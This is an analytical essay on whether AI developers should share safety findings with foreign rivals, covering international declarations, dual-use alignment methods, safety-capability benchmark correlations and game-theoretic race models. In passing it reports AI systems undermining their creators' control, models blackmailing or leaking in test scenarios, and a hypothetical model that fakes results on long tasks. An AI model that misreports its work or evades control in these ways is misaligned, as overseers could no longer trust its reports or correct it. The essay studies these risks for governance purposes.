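The Venice statement would require developers to demonstrate the safety of their models to authorities in their own country and accept independent audits. Those authorities would coordinate with their foreign counterparts on incident reporting and contingency plans. It would not require companies to send their findings to foreign competitors, though its title might suggest a broader duty. The participants wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for independent safety research, through funds that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development.

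Later meetings identified dangers that rival states share. In Shanghai in 2025, participants pointed to evidence that some AI systems already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. The London meeting in 2026 focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the meeting's declaration warned that attackers with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Such attackers could threaten both China and the United States, so each country has a selfish reason to want the other's models to resist misuse.

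*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which came from a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026, addresses companies more directly. It concludes that companies and nations should share certain safety information "even when they believe themselves to be competitors", just as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety while competing for sales. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. However, the recommendation covers information that gives competitors little advantage, such as risk thresholds, evaluations and some ways of verifying claims. It therefore supports sharing the test in the invented example more clearly than sharing the training change.

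Chinese leaders often use the phrase "global public good" more broadly. In a message to an industry expo in September 2025, President Xi Jinping wrote that AI itself should be an international public good (Cao, Tan and Deng, *Global cooperation in AI highlighted*, 2025). That is an argument for wide access to the technology, which goes well beyond exchanging safety findings. Both ideas appear in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-convened body, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. The report says that AI's risks cross borders and "no nation can remain unaffected", and it criticises export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset. American officials may suspect that such appeals are partly meant to weaken those controls, but a developer can agree that the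 risks are shared without accepting the criticism of export controls.

Xi spoke more specifically about safety at the World AI Conference in July 2026, calling for efforts to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes this as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubts that the speech shows concern about misaligned models in the sense that safety researchers intend. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a wider meaning of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power.

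### Does a company have to supply a public good?

Even if safety from AI catastrophe is a global public good, that alone does not oblige a private company to supply it. National defence is a standard example of a public good, and governments fund it through taxes because they do not expect companies to provide it for free. Economic theory predicts that companies will do too little safety research, which is a reason for someone to fund more of it, but does not show that whoever makes a discovery must give it away.

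Governments could share the cost. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that developers choose which safety projects to support and that the government add money through quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with many backers. In the usual version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If ten developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $100 million in total, while a single gift of $10 million would attract no extra money. A government could require funded projects to publish their results, at least where publication is safe.

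The objection that a duty to share would discourage research is weaker for findings that already exist. A company may need years and a large budget to develop a safeguard method, and it might not start if it expected to give the result away. But a duty to warn others about a fault its researchers found during ordinary work would discourage little research. Economic analysis then shows how much good the warning could do, while the duty rests on the moral case for protecting the people at risk.

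Companies may also benefit from each other's safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that preventing an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could protect the whole industry's profits by preserving public trust. This gives a US developer some reason to help a foreign rival, but perhaps not enough. The US developer might gain from an accident if customers blamed only Chinese models and switched to American ones.

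The same paper raises the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning actors decide independently and with imperfect knowledge, at least one is more likely to make a harmful mistake. Exchanging information can reduce this danger, for example by alerting a laboratory to a hazard it has missed. But the curse also applies to publication. If nine of the ten developers who know of a risky method rightly keep it private, the tenth can still publish it out of overconfidence. A developer therefore has good reason to consult others who understand a potentially dangerous method before publishing it.

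### Whose aims does alignment serve?

A further objection is that an aligned model serves its developers' aims even if those aims are bad. Bengio (2024) warns in *National and International Security in an AGI Context* that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent system could exploit its intellectual power. A better alignment method could therefore both prevent accidents and give its user more reliable control over others.

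Freedom from accidents is non-rival, but an advantage in power is rival, because one army's relative gain is another's loss. The same method can therefore be a public good when it prevents accidents and a private advantage in a struggle for power. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) similarly does not treat all alignment work as a public benefit, and recommends that governments and other public-interest bodies specifically support the work that reduces accidents or misuse.

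One reply is that a state gains little from powerful AI that it cannot control. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) treats concentration of power and loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. Other states can deter or bargain with a government that controls its AI, but perhaps not with a system that no one controls. Some help to a rival is therefore reasonable if loss of control is the greater danger. The argument is much less persuasive if the rival's models are already fairly controllable and its government would use better ones to dominate other people.

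Another reply is that secrecy may not preserve the advantage for long. Blomquist and colleagues observe that restrictions on safety techniques are often temporary and that AI researchers have usually published their work openly. If a rival would discover a method within a year anyway, withholding it protects the advantage for only that year. But the safety benefit of sharing it would also last only a year, so early rediscovery reduces both the advantage and the benefit without showing which is larger.

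The objection applies mainly to safeguard methods, since a hazard warning gives its recipient little new power. If the developer in the invented example gives its training change to the startup or the European laboratory, it mainly loses a commercial advantage, which a licence fee or public funding could make up for. But if a hostile army used the change to make its models more dependable, money could not compensate the people it harmed with them.

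## Which findings make a rival safer without making it stronger?

A developer may want a foreign rival's models to be safer but not more powerful. This is hard because many safety findings are dual-use, meaning that they can also make a model more capable or more dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares areas of safety research by what a country would risk if it worked on them with a rival. Its 22 authors, from universities and policy institutes including Oxford, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, use the United States and China as their main case.

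### Four risks and four areas of research

Such cooperation already happens. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in AI safety, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Universities check partners against sanctions lists and look for military links, and companies report certain investments. Bucknall and colleagues argue that few of these checks take account of how a particular technology works. They add four risks that matter for AI safety research:

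- It could advance the most capable AI systems anywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the leader, and so narrow the leader's advantage.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology. For example, researchers who model an AI cyberattack may need to know the weaknesses of their country's networks.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides use.

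They then rate four areas of research against each risk:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification mechanisms** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols and best practices** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Shared infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
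| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

A verification mechanism lets an outsider check a claim about a model or a data centre, whereas an evaluation is meant to discover something new. An evaluator might investigate what data a developer used to train a model, while a verifier would check a claim that the developer used a particular dataset. Rivals can agree beforehand which claims to check, so neither has to reveal much else. This resembles the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

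Some risk remains, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also learn how its owner protects it, and a rival that helps to write the checking software could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying people to find flaws in it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites as a precedent the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which relied on intensive monitoring and custom equipment that protected each side's secrets. It also suggests zero-knowledge methods, which use cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

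Protocols are best suited to making a rival safer without making it stronger, because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. For instance, rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on what a report of one should contain and who should receive it. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour themselves.

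The other two areas are riskier. A rival could use a shared computing cluster to build harmful systems, and an evaluation of weapons knowledge may require specialists to reveal some of it. Bucknall and colleagues still do not advise against cooperation in these areas. Sharing software for running evaluations, such as the British government's *Inspect*, carries less risk than sharing the dangerous questions that someone might run on it.

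These ratings rest on expert judgement. The authors give reasons for each one but report no survey, experiment or scoring formula that another team could repeat. They say their lists of risks and areas are incomplete, and they do not estimate the benefits of cooperating in each area. That omission matters because protocols may be safe to share partly because they teach the recipient little. The ratings also concern cooperation, which often means joint work, whereas a developer can send a one-page warning without giving anyone access to its systems.

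A larger gap for the invented example is that none of the four areas covers methods of training a model to behave better, so the paper does not rate anything like the developer's training change. It mentions such methods mainly as a source of "capability externalities", or side effects that make models more capable.

### How a safety finding can strengthen its recipient

Training from human feedback is the best-known safety technique that also made models more useful. A language model first learns to predict text, which does not teach it to follow a user's instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model further in three steps:

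1. People wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. The first model then practised on new prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The resulting models made up information 21% of the time on tasks such as summarising a text, compared with 41% for GPT-3, and produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked them to be respectful. They were also much more useful. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A technique that can make up for a hundredfold difference in size is a considerable advantage for a laboratory short of computing power. *AI Alignment Strategies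 from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that human-feedback training is commercially valuable because it includes training in helpfulness.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sped up AI development. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online debate soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, one participant credited the technique with most of the chatbot's success and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. A defender of the research replied that training on good dialogues would have worked nearly as well and that other developers would have adopted human feedback anyway, and guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Both estimates are rough, and they concern the whole industry, so a technique that barely sped up overall development could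 still help a laboratory that is behind.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the American company Anthropic described training a model to criticise and revise its own answers, and using a model's judgements instead of human rankings to teach it which answers are less harmful. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this approach to its open-weight model V3, using the model's own votes as feedback. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits the approach with "notable alignment effects" and with "significantly enhancing the performance" of V3 in subjective evaluations. It does not give separate figures for safety and usefulness, so the size of each gain is unknown. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports both kinds of gain in other models, which became more harmless than models trained on human feedback alone, made up less information and did better on some reasoning tasks.

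A test can also strengthen the developer that receives it. The questions in a biological weapons test are dangerous, and the scores could guide a developer that wanted to build a model with that knowledge. Testers also look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, because a weak attempt could miss a danger. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. Running the test in a secure environment that keeps the questions private may avoid some of this exposure.

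The details of a fix can also reveal how its developer trains models. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed that they had hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for the first step of training, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. With these numbers, a competitor doesn't have to work out by trial and error how much data it needs. A laboratory that wanted only to make its model less toxic would also learn much of how to build a better product.

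Alignment methods can also serve bad aims without teaching a model any new skill. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use these methods for censorship, but it opposes halting the research because badly aligned models also hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. The paper calls for research into safeguards that would prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a model's behaviour. Such safeguards, if researchers can find them, would be easier to share with a rival.

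### Measuring safety and capability together

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and found the single dimension along which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

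| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

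For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests were hardly distinct from tests of capability. A laboratory could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a laboratory advertises such a gain as progress on safety. More capable models were worse at resisting sycophancy, so a remedy for that would have provided something that greater capability did not. Ren and colleagues also found that intuition was a poor guide to which safety tests would follow capability, and recommended measuring the correlation each time.

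Those models are now old, but newer studies also find that the answer depends on the kind of safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 48 tests using results from 53 models. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same safety concept, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

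They also found that tests with the same answer format often agreed with one another more than tests of the same concept did. So if a developer sends a rival a test and the rival's score improves, the rival may not have removed the fault the test was meant to detect.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents' safety with their scores on knowledge tests. Across up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. The two safety correlations were unstable, moving to −0.16 and +0.34 when the sample grew to about 40 models. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on their developer. Amazon's Nova Pro and Mistral's Mistral Large were within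 three percentage points of each other on a graduate-level science test, but scored 0.75 and 0.24 for not completing harmful tasks, where 1 is safest. Part of this gap may reflect failed attempts, which count as safe. Still, it suggests that developers' choices affect safety separately from knowledge, and a developer might be able to share some of those choices without making a rival much more capable.

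Several other results also suggest that a model's safety depends on more than its capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in everyday situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that training aimed specifically at safety reduced the agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general capability improvements would predict.

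All these correlations compare different models. They do not show what happens to one laboratory that adopts one safeguard, because a larger training budget could raise both scores without either affecting the other. Experiments that apply a safeguard to a model and measure the change come closer, and their results vary:

- **Capability falls.** *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which human-feedback training made models worse at translation and reading comprehension. In another experiment, a reasoning model lost more general ability the safer it became. Researchers call this loss a safety tax or alignment tax.
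- **Capability barely changes.** *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) removes from each safety update the part that would disturb a model's general skills. It improved on existing methods across seven safety tests, with almost no loss on seven capability tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the ordinary training data and also reports only a marginal effect on general capability.
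- **Capability rises.** In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, instead of only for the final answer, made it better at mathematics. The researchers also considered this safer, because it trains the model to follow reasoning that people endorse. They called the gain a negative alignment tax and did not know whether it would extend beyond mathematics.

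A rival has little reason to adopt a safeguard that makes its models worse, and would most eagerly adopt one that makes them better. The best safeguards to share are therefore those that improve safety with little effect on capability. Even these can help a rival in ways that test scores don't measure, because a safeguard that leaves scores unchanged may still make a model dependable enough for an army to use.

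### Rating the findings

The ratings below cover the things a developer might send, and are based on this evidence and the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues. They are also judgements about typical cases.

| Finding | Safety gain for the recipient | Capability gain for the recipient | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard warning** | Moderate: the recipient can avoid the danger but must find its own remedy | Low: it contains no method, though it may prevent a wasted training run | Low: it mainly shows that the sender has studied the problem |
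| **Test** | Moderate: it finds a fault but does not remove it | Low for most tests of misbehaviour, moderate if it includes ways to draw out a model's best performance | Low for most misbehaviour, high for weapons or hacking knowledge |
| **Safeguard method** | High: it reduces the danger directly, if the recipient adopts it | Low to high: some methods barely affect capability and others raise it | High: working details can reveal the sender's data and training process |
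| **Incident report** | Moderate: it shows that a danger is real and what brought it about | Low: it describes a failure, not how to build something | Moderate: it may describe the sender's security, customers or unreleased models |
| **Verification tool** | Moderate: it repairs nothing, but lets each side check the other's promises | Low: it confirms claims that someone has already made | Low to moderate: an inspector may learn about chips or security |

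A sender can often improve these ratings by leaving out details. An incident report can describe what a model did without naming the customer or the security flaw the model exploited, and a sender can share the general idea of a safeguard without the code. The recipient then has more work to do and may get the fix wrong.

### What the developer in the example can send

The warning in the invented example reveals almost nothing about the developer's methods, because most of the industry already uses the training step it mentions. The developer can leave out the size of its models, the experiments that exposed the fault and its progress on longer tasks.

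Sharing the test needs more care. Each task takes a model days to complete, and tasks that long are expensive to write. A rival that received all of them could use them to train models to be better at long tasks in general. The developer could instead send a few examples, with instructions for adding an impossible part to tasks the recipient already has. The recipient could then check its own model without gaining a large set of training material.

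Suppose the fix is to compare the model's report with a record of the commands it ran, and to reward it for admitting failure. The idea can be stated in a sentence, but the working version also includes the grader's code, the size of each reward and the mixture of tasks. Together, these details would show a competitor much of how the developer trains its models for long projects.

The developer could give the startup the working version of the fix under a confidentiality agreement. It could offer the European laboratory the same, as long as the laboratory did not publish the developer's code with its next model. It would have to consider separately which remedies suit weights that are already public. The developer could send the Chinese laboratory the warning and the sample tasks with little risk. Whether to share the idea behind the fix as well is harder to decide, because it would make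 the laboratory's models more useful as well as more honest. The developer should withhold both versions of the fix from the military laboratory, and it has little reason to send sample tasks when a published warning would alert the laboratory to the fault.

### When safety and capability cannot be separated

One objection to this division is that a warning already contains part of the fix. A competent laboratory that knows which training step causes the fault can stop searching elsewhere and may find a remedy within weeks. The developer would then have helped the laboratory almost as much as by sending the remedy.

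That is a fair criticism of any claim that warnings are free of risk. But the recipient would still have to use its own researchers' time, and it would not get the sender's code, data or reward settings. The developer can also adjust how much it discloses, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of cameras without banning the flights. It might first say only that the fault appears in long tasks with automatic grading, then disclose the exact task length if recipients cannot reproduce the fault. If the warning is too vague, a laboratory that cannot find the fault may conclude that it does not exist.

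A second, harder objection is that the safety gain and the capability gain in this example are largely the same thing, because honest reports make a model both safer and more useful. The developer can't word the finding so that a rival gets one without the other. It must therefore judge whether the rival is more dangerous with the fault or without it, which depends partly on whether the rival would respond to the fix by developing faster.

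The objection applies less to some findings, such as the safeguards that barely changed capability. Before sharing a fix, a developer could also train two small models, one with the fix and one without, and compare them on tests of safety and general capability. If only the safety scores improved, the case for sharing would be stronger, although the result may not hold for larger models. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method could help irresponsible or malicious people. The test results would provide some evidence for that assessment, and a government or an outside expert could use them to challenge the developer's decision.

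## When does helping a rival become safer lower the total risk?

A laboratory that receives a safeguard may take greater risks because each step is now less dangerous. It might start its next training run sooner, test for less time, or give its models work that had seemed too dangerous. This is called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) distinguishes it from moral hazard, which arises when someone else will bear the loss. A laboratory that compensates still bears its own share of any disaster. If it compensates enough, sharing the safeguard can leave everyone in more danger.

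### A condition for sharing a fix

Suppose a rival's present pace of development carries a risk *r* of catastrophe over some period. A shared fix cuts the risk at any given pace by a fraction *s*, so the risk falls to (1 − *s*)*r* if the rival changes nothing else. If the rival then moves to a faster pace that multiplies risk by *k*, the risk becomes (1 − *s*)*kr*. This is lower than the original *r* only if

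(1 − *s*)*k* < 1.

For example, a rival accepts a 4% risk at a slow pace and would face 10% at a fast one, so *k* is 2.5. A fix halves both figures:

| | Slow pace | Fast pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the fix** | 4% | 10% |
| **With the fix** | 2% | 5% |

If the rival stays slow, the fix cuts its risk from 4% to 2%. But a rival that thought a 10% risk too dangerous may accept 5% in order to move faster. Its risk would then rise from 4% to 5%, because the fix halves the risk but the faster pace multiplies it by 2.5. At that pace, a fix that removed 60% of the risk would leave it at 4%, and one that removed 80% would lower it to 2%. The developer may not know which pace the rival will choose, but in this example sharing lowers the expected risk if the chance that the rival speeds up is below two in three.

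If the rival is already moving as fast as it can, the same fix cuts its risk from 10% to 5%, and *k* is 1. Risk compensation is therefore mainly a problem with rivals that are moving slower because they fear an accident.

Small improvements are the easiest to cancel out:

| Share of the rival's risk that the fix removes | Sharing raises the risk if the faster pace multiplies it by more than |
|---|---|
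| 10% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |

The first column refers to the rival's total risk, not just the risk from one fault. The training change in the invented example might stop models from faking results altogether, but if faked results made up only a quarter of a laboratory's total risk, *s* would be 25%. A faster pace that raised the remaining risk by 40% would then more than cancel the gain.

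The sender may also speed up to protect its lead. Suppose it already uses the fix and runs a 2% risk at the slow pace. If the two laboratories' risks are independent, their combined risk before sharing is 5.9%. If the rival speeds up and the sender follows, each runs a 5% risk and the combined risk rises to 9.8%.

### A warning without a fix

A hazard warning without a fix doesn't make development safer at any given pace, so *s* is zero and the warning works only by changing what the recipient believes. Suppose a laboratory is moving fast because it thinks the risk is 3%, when it is really 10%. If the warning persuades it to slow down, the risk falls to 4%, and *k* is 0.4. If it ignores the warning, the risk stays at 10%. Risk compensation becomes possible only if the laboratory then builds its own fix.

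Competition may keep a laboratory from slowing down even if it believes the warning. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that would end both their profits. Each firm can stop for good and keep earning from the technology it already has. When the danger is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever the other does. Each prefers to stop if the danger is high, provided the other stops too.

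The model includes no warnings because its firms already know how dangerous each step is, but it suggests how a warning could help. If a warning convinced both firms that the danger was high, each would want to stop as long as the other did, though they would also need to see each other stop. When they see this immediately, neither goes past a definite threshold. If the delay is too long, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. Unlike a warning, a safeguard raises the threshold, because lower danger gives both firms reason to go further before stopping.

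*Racing to Ruin* allows for caution, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which coming second is so bad that players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. A warning wouldn't change what such a rival does. Sharing a fix would still reduce the risk, because the rival would have no caution to give up and *k* would therefore be 1. A critic of sharing can't consistently argue both that a rival ignores danger completely and that a safeguard would make it more reckless.

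### Risk compensation in models of races

Stafford and colleagues analyse two states racing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A weaker version that the state understands better is safer, and at the third level of knowledge the technology is completely safe. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster and *e* if its rival wins the race. Stafford and colleagues call *e* enmity and set it between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

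In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. The states' behaviour depends on the chance that deploying their most powerful version causes a disaster:

- **Below about 17%:** both states deploy it at every stage of the race.
- **Between about 17% and 20%:** the state that is behind deploys nothing unless it catches up.
- **Above about 20%:** the leader waits as well, and if the states draw level they deploy only the safer version.

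Research that cut this chance from just above 20% to just below 17% would raise the overall probability of disaster, because both states would stop holding back. This is a best case, since Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome.

Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous but weakens the objection from risk compensation. Bitter rivals are already willing to deploy their most powerful versions, so a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the overall risk. In this model, a friendly laboratory is more cautious to begin with, so it has more room to respond to an American developer's fix by taking greater risks. This result applies only to accidents, not deliberate harm.

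Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it can reduce the danger substantially. Another option is to make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over a riskier one. In their model, a fix that helps a rival catch up can make the rival less desperate and lower the risk if enmity is high and the rival could plausibly win with what it already has. If enmity is moderate or the rival is far behind, the fix gives it a reason to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

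*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder effect among three competing companies. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Developing them earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. In the main scenario, the companies devote half their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the companies keep the same pace, the chance falls to 63%. But they respond by raising the share for capability research to 61%, which brings the chance back up to 66%.

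In the condition, *s* is 0.16 and *k* is about 1.05, so the risk is multiplied by 0.88. The companies offset about a quarter of the safety gain. For larger improvements in safety research, they offset between 26% and 34%.

The two models differ partly because Gan's companies are already racing hard and adjust their pace gradually, while the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* switch between a few strategies. Gan also models only domestic competitors, so the results are better evidence that compensation can be partial than that it would be partial in China.

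### Information about a rival's progress

A well-known result from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is that more information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding a disaster, so a team can gain speed only by accepting more danger. As in the later model, enmity measures how bad it is for a team when another wins.

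The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 0.4** | 60% | 82% | 73% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, because none of them can tell whether cutting corners would be worth it. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with low capability has a reason to take risks. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions when the other team is close behind. The second row shows that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

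Teams in this model cannot share safeguards with each other. Each team's safety precautions slow it down, and the model includes no discovery that could reduce that slowdown. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about revealing how advanced one's AI systems are, but not evidence against sharing safety methods. Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, and less enmity lowers the risk in their model.

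Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend the model by adding luck, so the team with the highest score no longer always wins. The decisiveness of the race, *m*, measures how much a small lead matters. If two states' scores differ by *d*, the odds that the leader wins are *e*ᵐᵈ to 1, where *e* is here the mathematical constant 2.718. With *m* at 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

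When capabilities are made public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. In simulations with high enmity, public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles to its own 40. Knowing this earlier might have slowed the race. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik revealed a close competitor and led President Eisenhower to give the lagging US satellite programme a higher priority. Both cases fit the theory, but the authors chose them as illustrations, and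 each has other possible explanations.

### When a warning reveals progress

It is hard to share safety information without revealing progress when only an advanced developer could have discovered the hazard. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets outside defenders reduce the danger, for instance by patching software, but it also reaches a rival, which can keep to its planned pace or accelerate. The warning confirms that rushing is dangerous but also suggests that the sender is ahead. The rival accelerates only if the hazard is a strong enough sign of progress.

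In the numerical example, the defenders' work cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a faster rival adds 4. A warning therefore reduces the risk as long as the rival accelerates less than 75% of the time. The outcome depends on how well the laboratory is rewarded for publishing:

- **Moderate reward:** the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings, and the overall chance of an accident falls by 0.02 percentage points.
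- **Large reward:** the rival always accelerates, and the chance rises by 0.08 points.
- **Moderate reward, with a confidential channel to defenders as well:** the rival accelerates after 8% of public warnings, and the chance falls by 0.16 points.

The overall changes are small partly because few projects produce a warning. The figures are illustrative, but whatever their values, a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the risk on average if its only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would also hurt it. It would not accept the burden of warning, or the stronger competition, unless it expected the defenders to do more good than the rival's response did harm. Subsidies or good publicity can give the laboratory another reason to publish, even when a warning would increase the risk.

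Advanced laboratories have the most to lose and are the least likely to report hazards. With the moderate reward, 18% of those that find a hazard report it, compared with 28% of other laboratories. A voluntary system may therefore miss many of the hazards found at the frontier.

The confidential channel works because the rival never sees the report, so it would not help in the invented example, where the other laboratories have to make the repair themselves. The developer can still conceal how far ahead it is. Competitors could get an idea of how long its training tasks have become from the exact task length at which models begin to fake results, which is another reason to begin with a less precise warning or to ask an intermediary to pass it on without naming the sender.

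There is some evidence that AI companies respond to news of each other's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The evidence on safety warnings is less clear. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. A week later OpenAI expanded a programme, begun in February, that gives trusted users access to its models for cyber defence. Public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic had also published figures on the model's abilities, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning.

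### What nobody has measured

None of these models contains a measured value of *k* for an AI developer. Nobody has measured how much danger a particular laboratory would accept, how bad it thinks losing would be, or how decisive a small lead is. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%. Gan sets the sensitivity of the commercial prize to speed at the value that makes the companies spend half their computing power on research. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

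Tests on small models can show how well a fix works on one fault, but *s* also depends on the rival's other risks. Estimating *k* is harder. As Ding notes, a researcher would have to compare what the rival did after a warning with the schedule it already had. Laboratories rarely publish those schedules.

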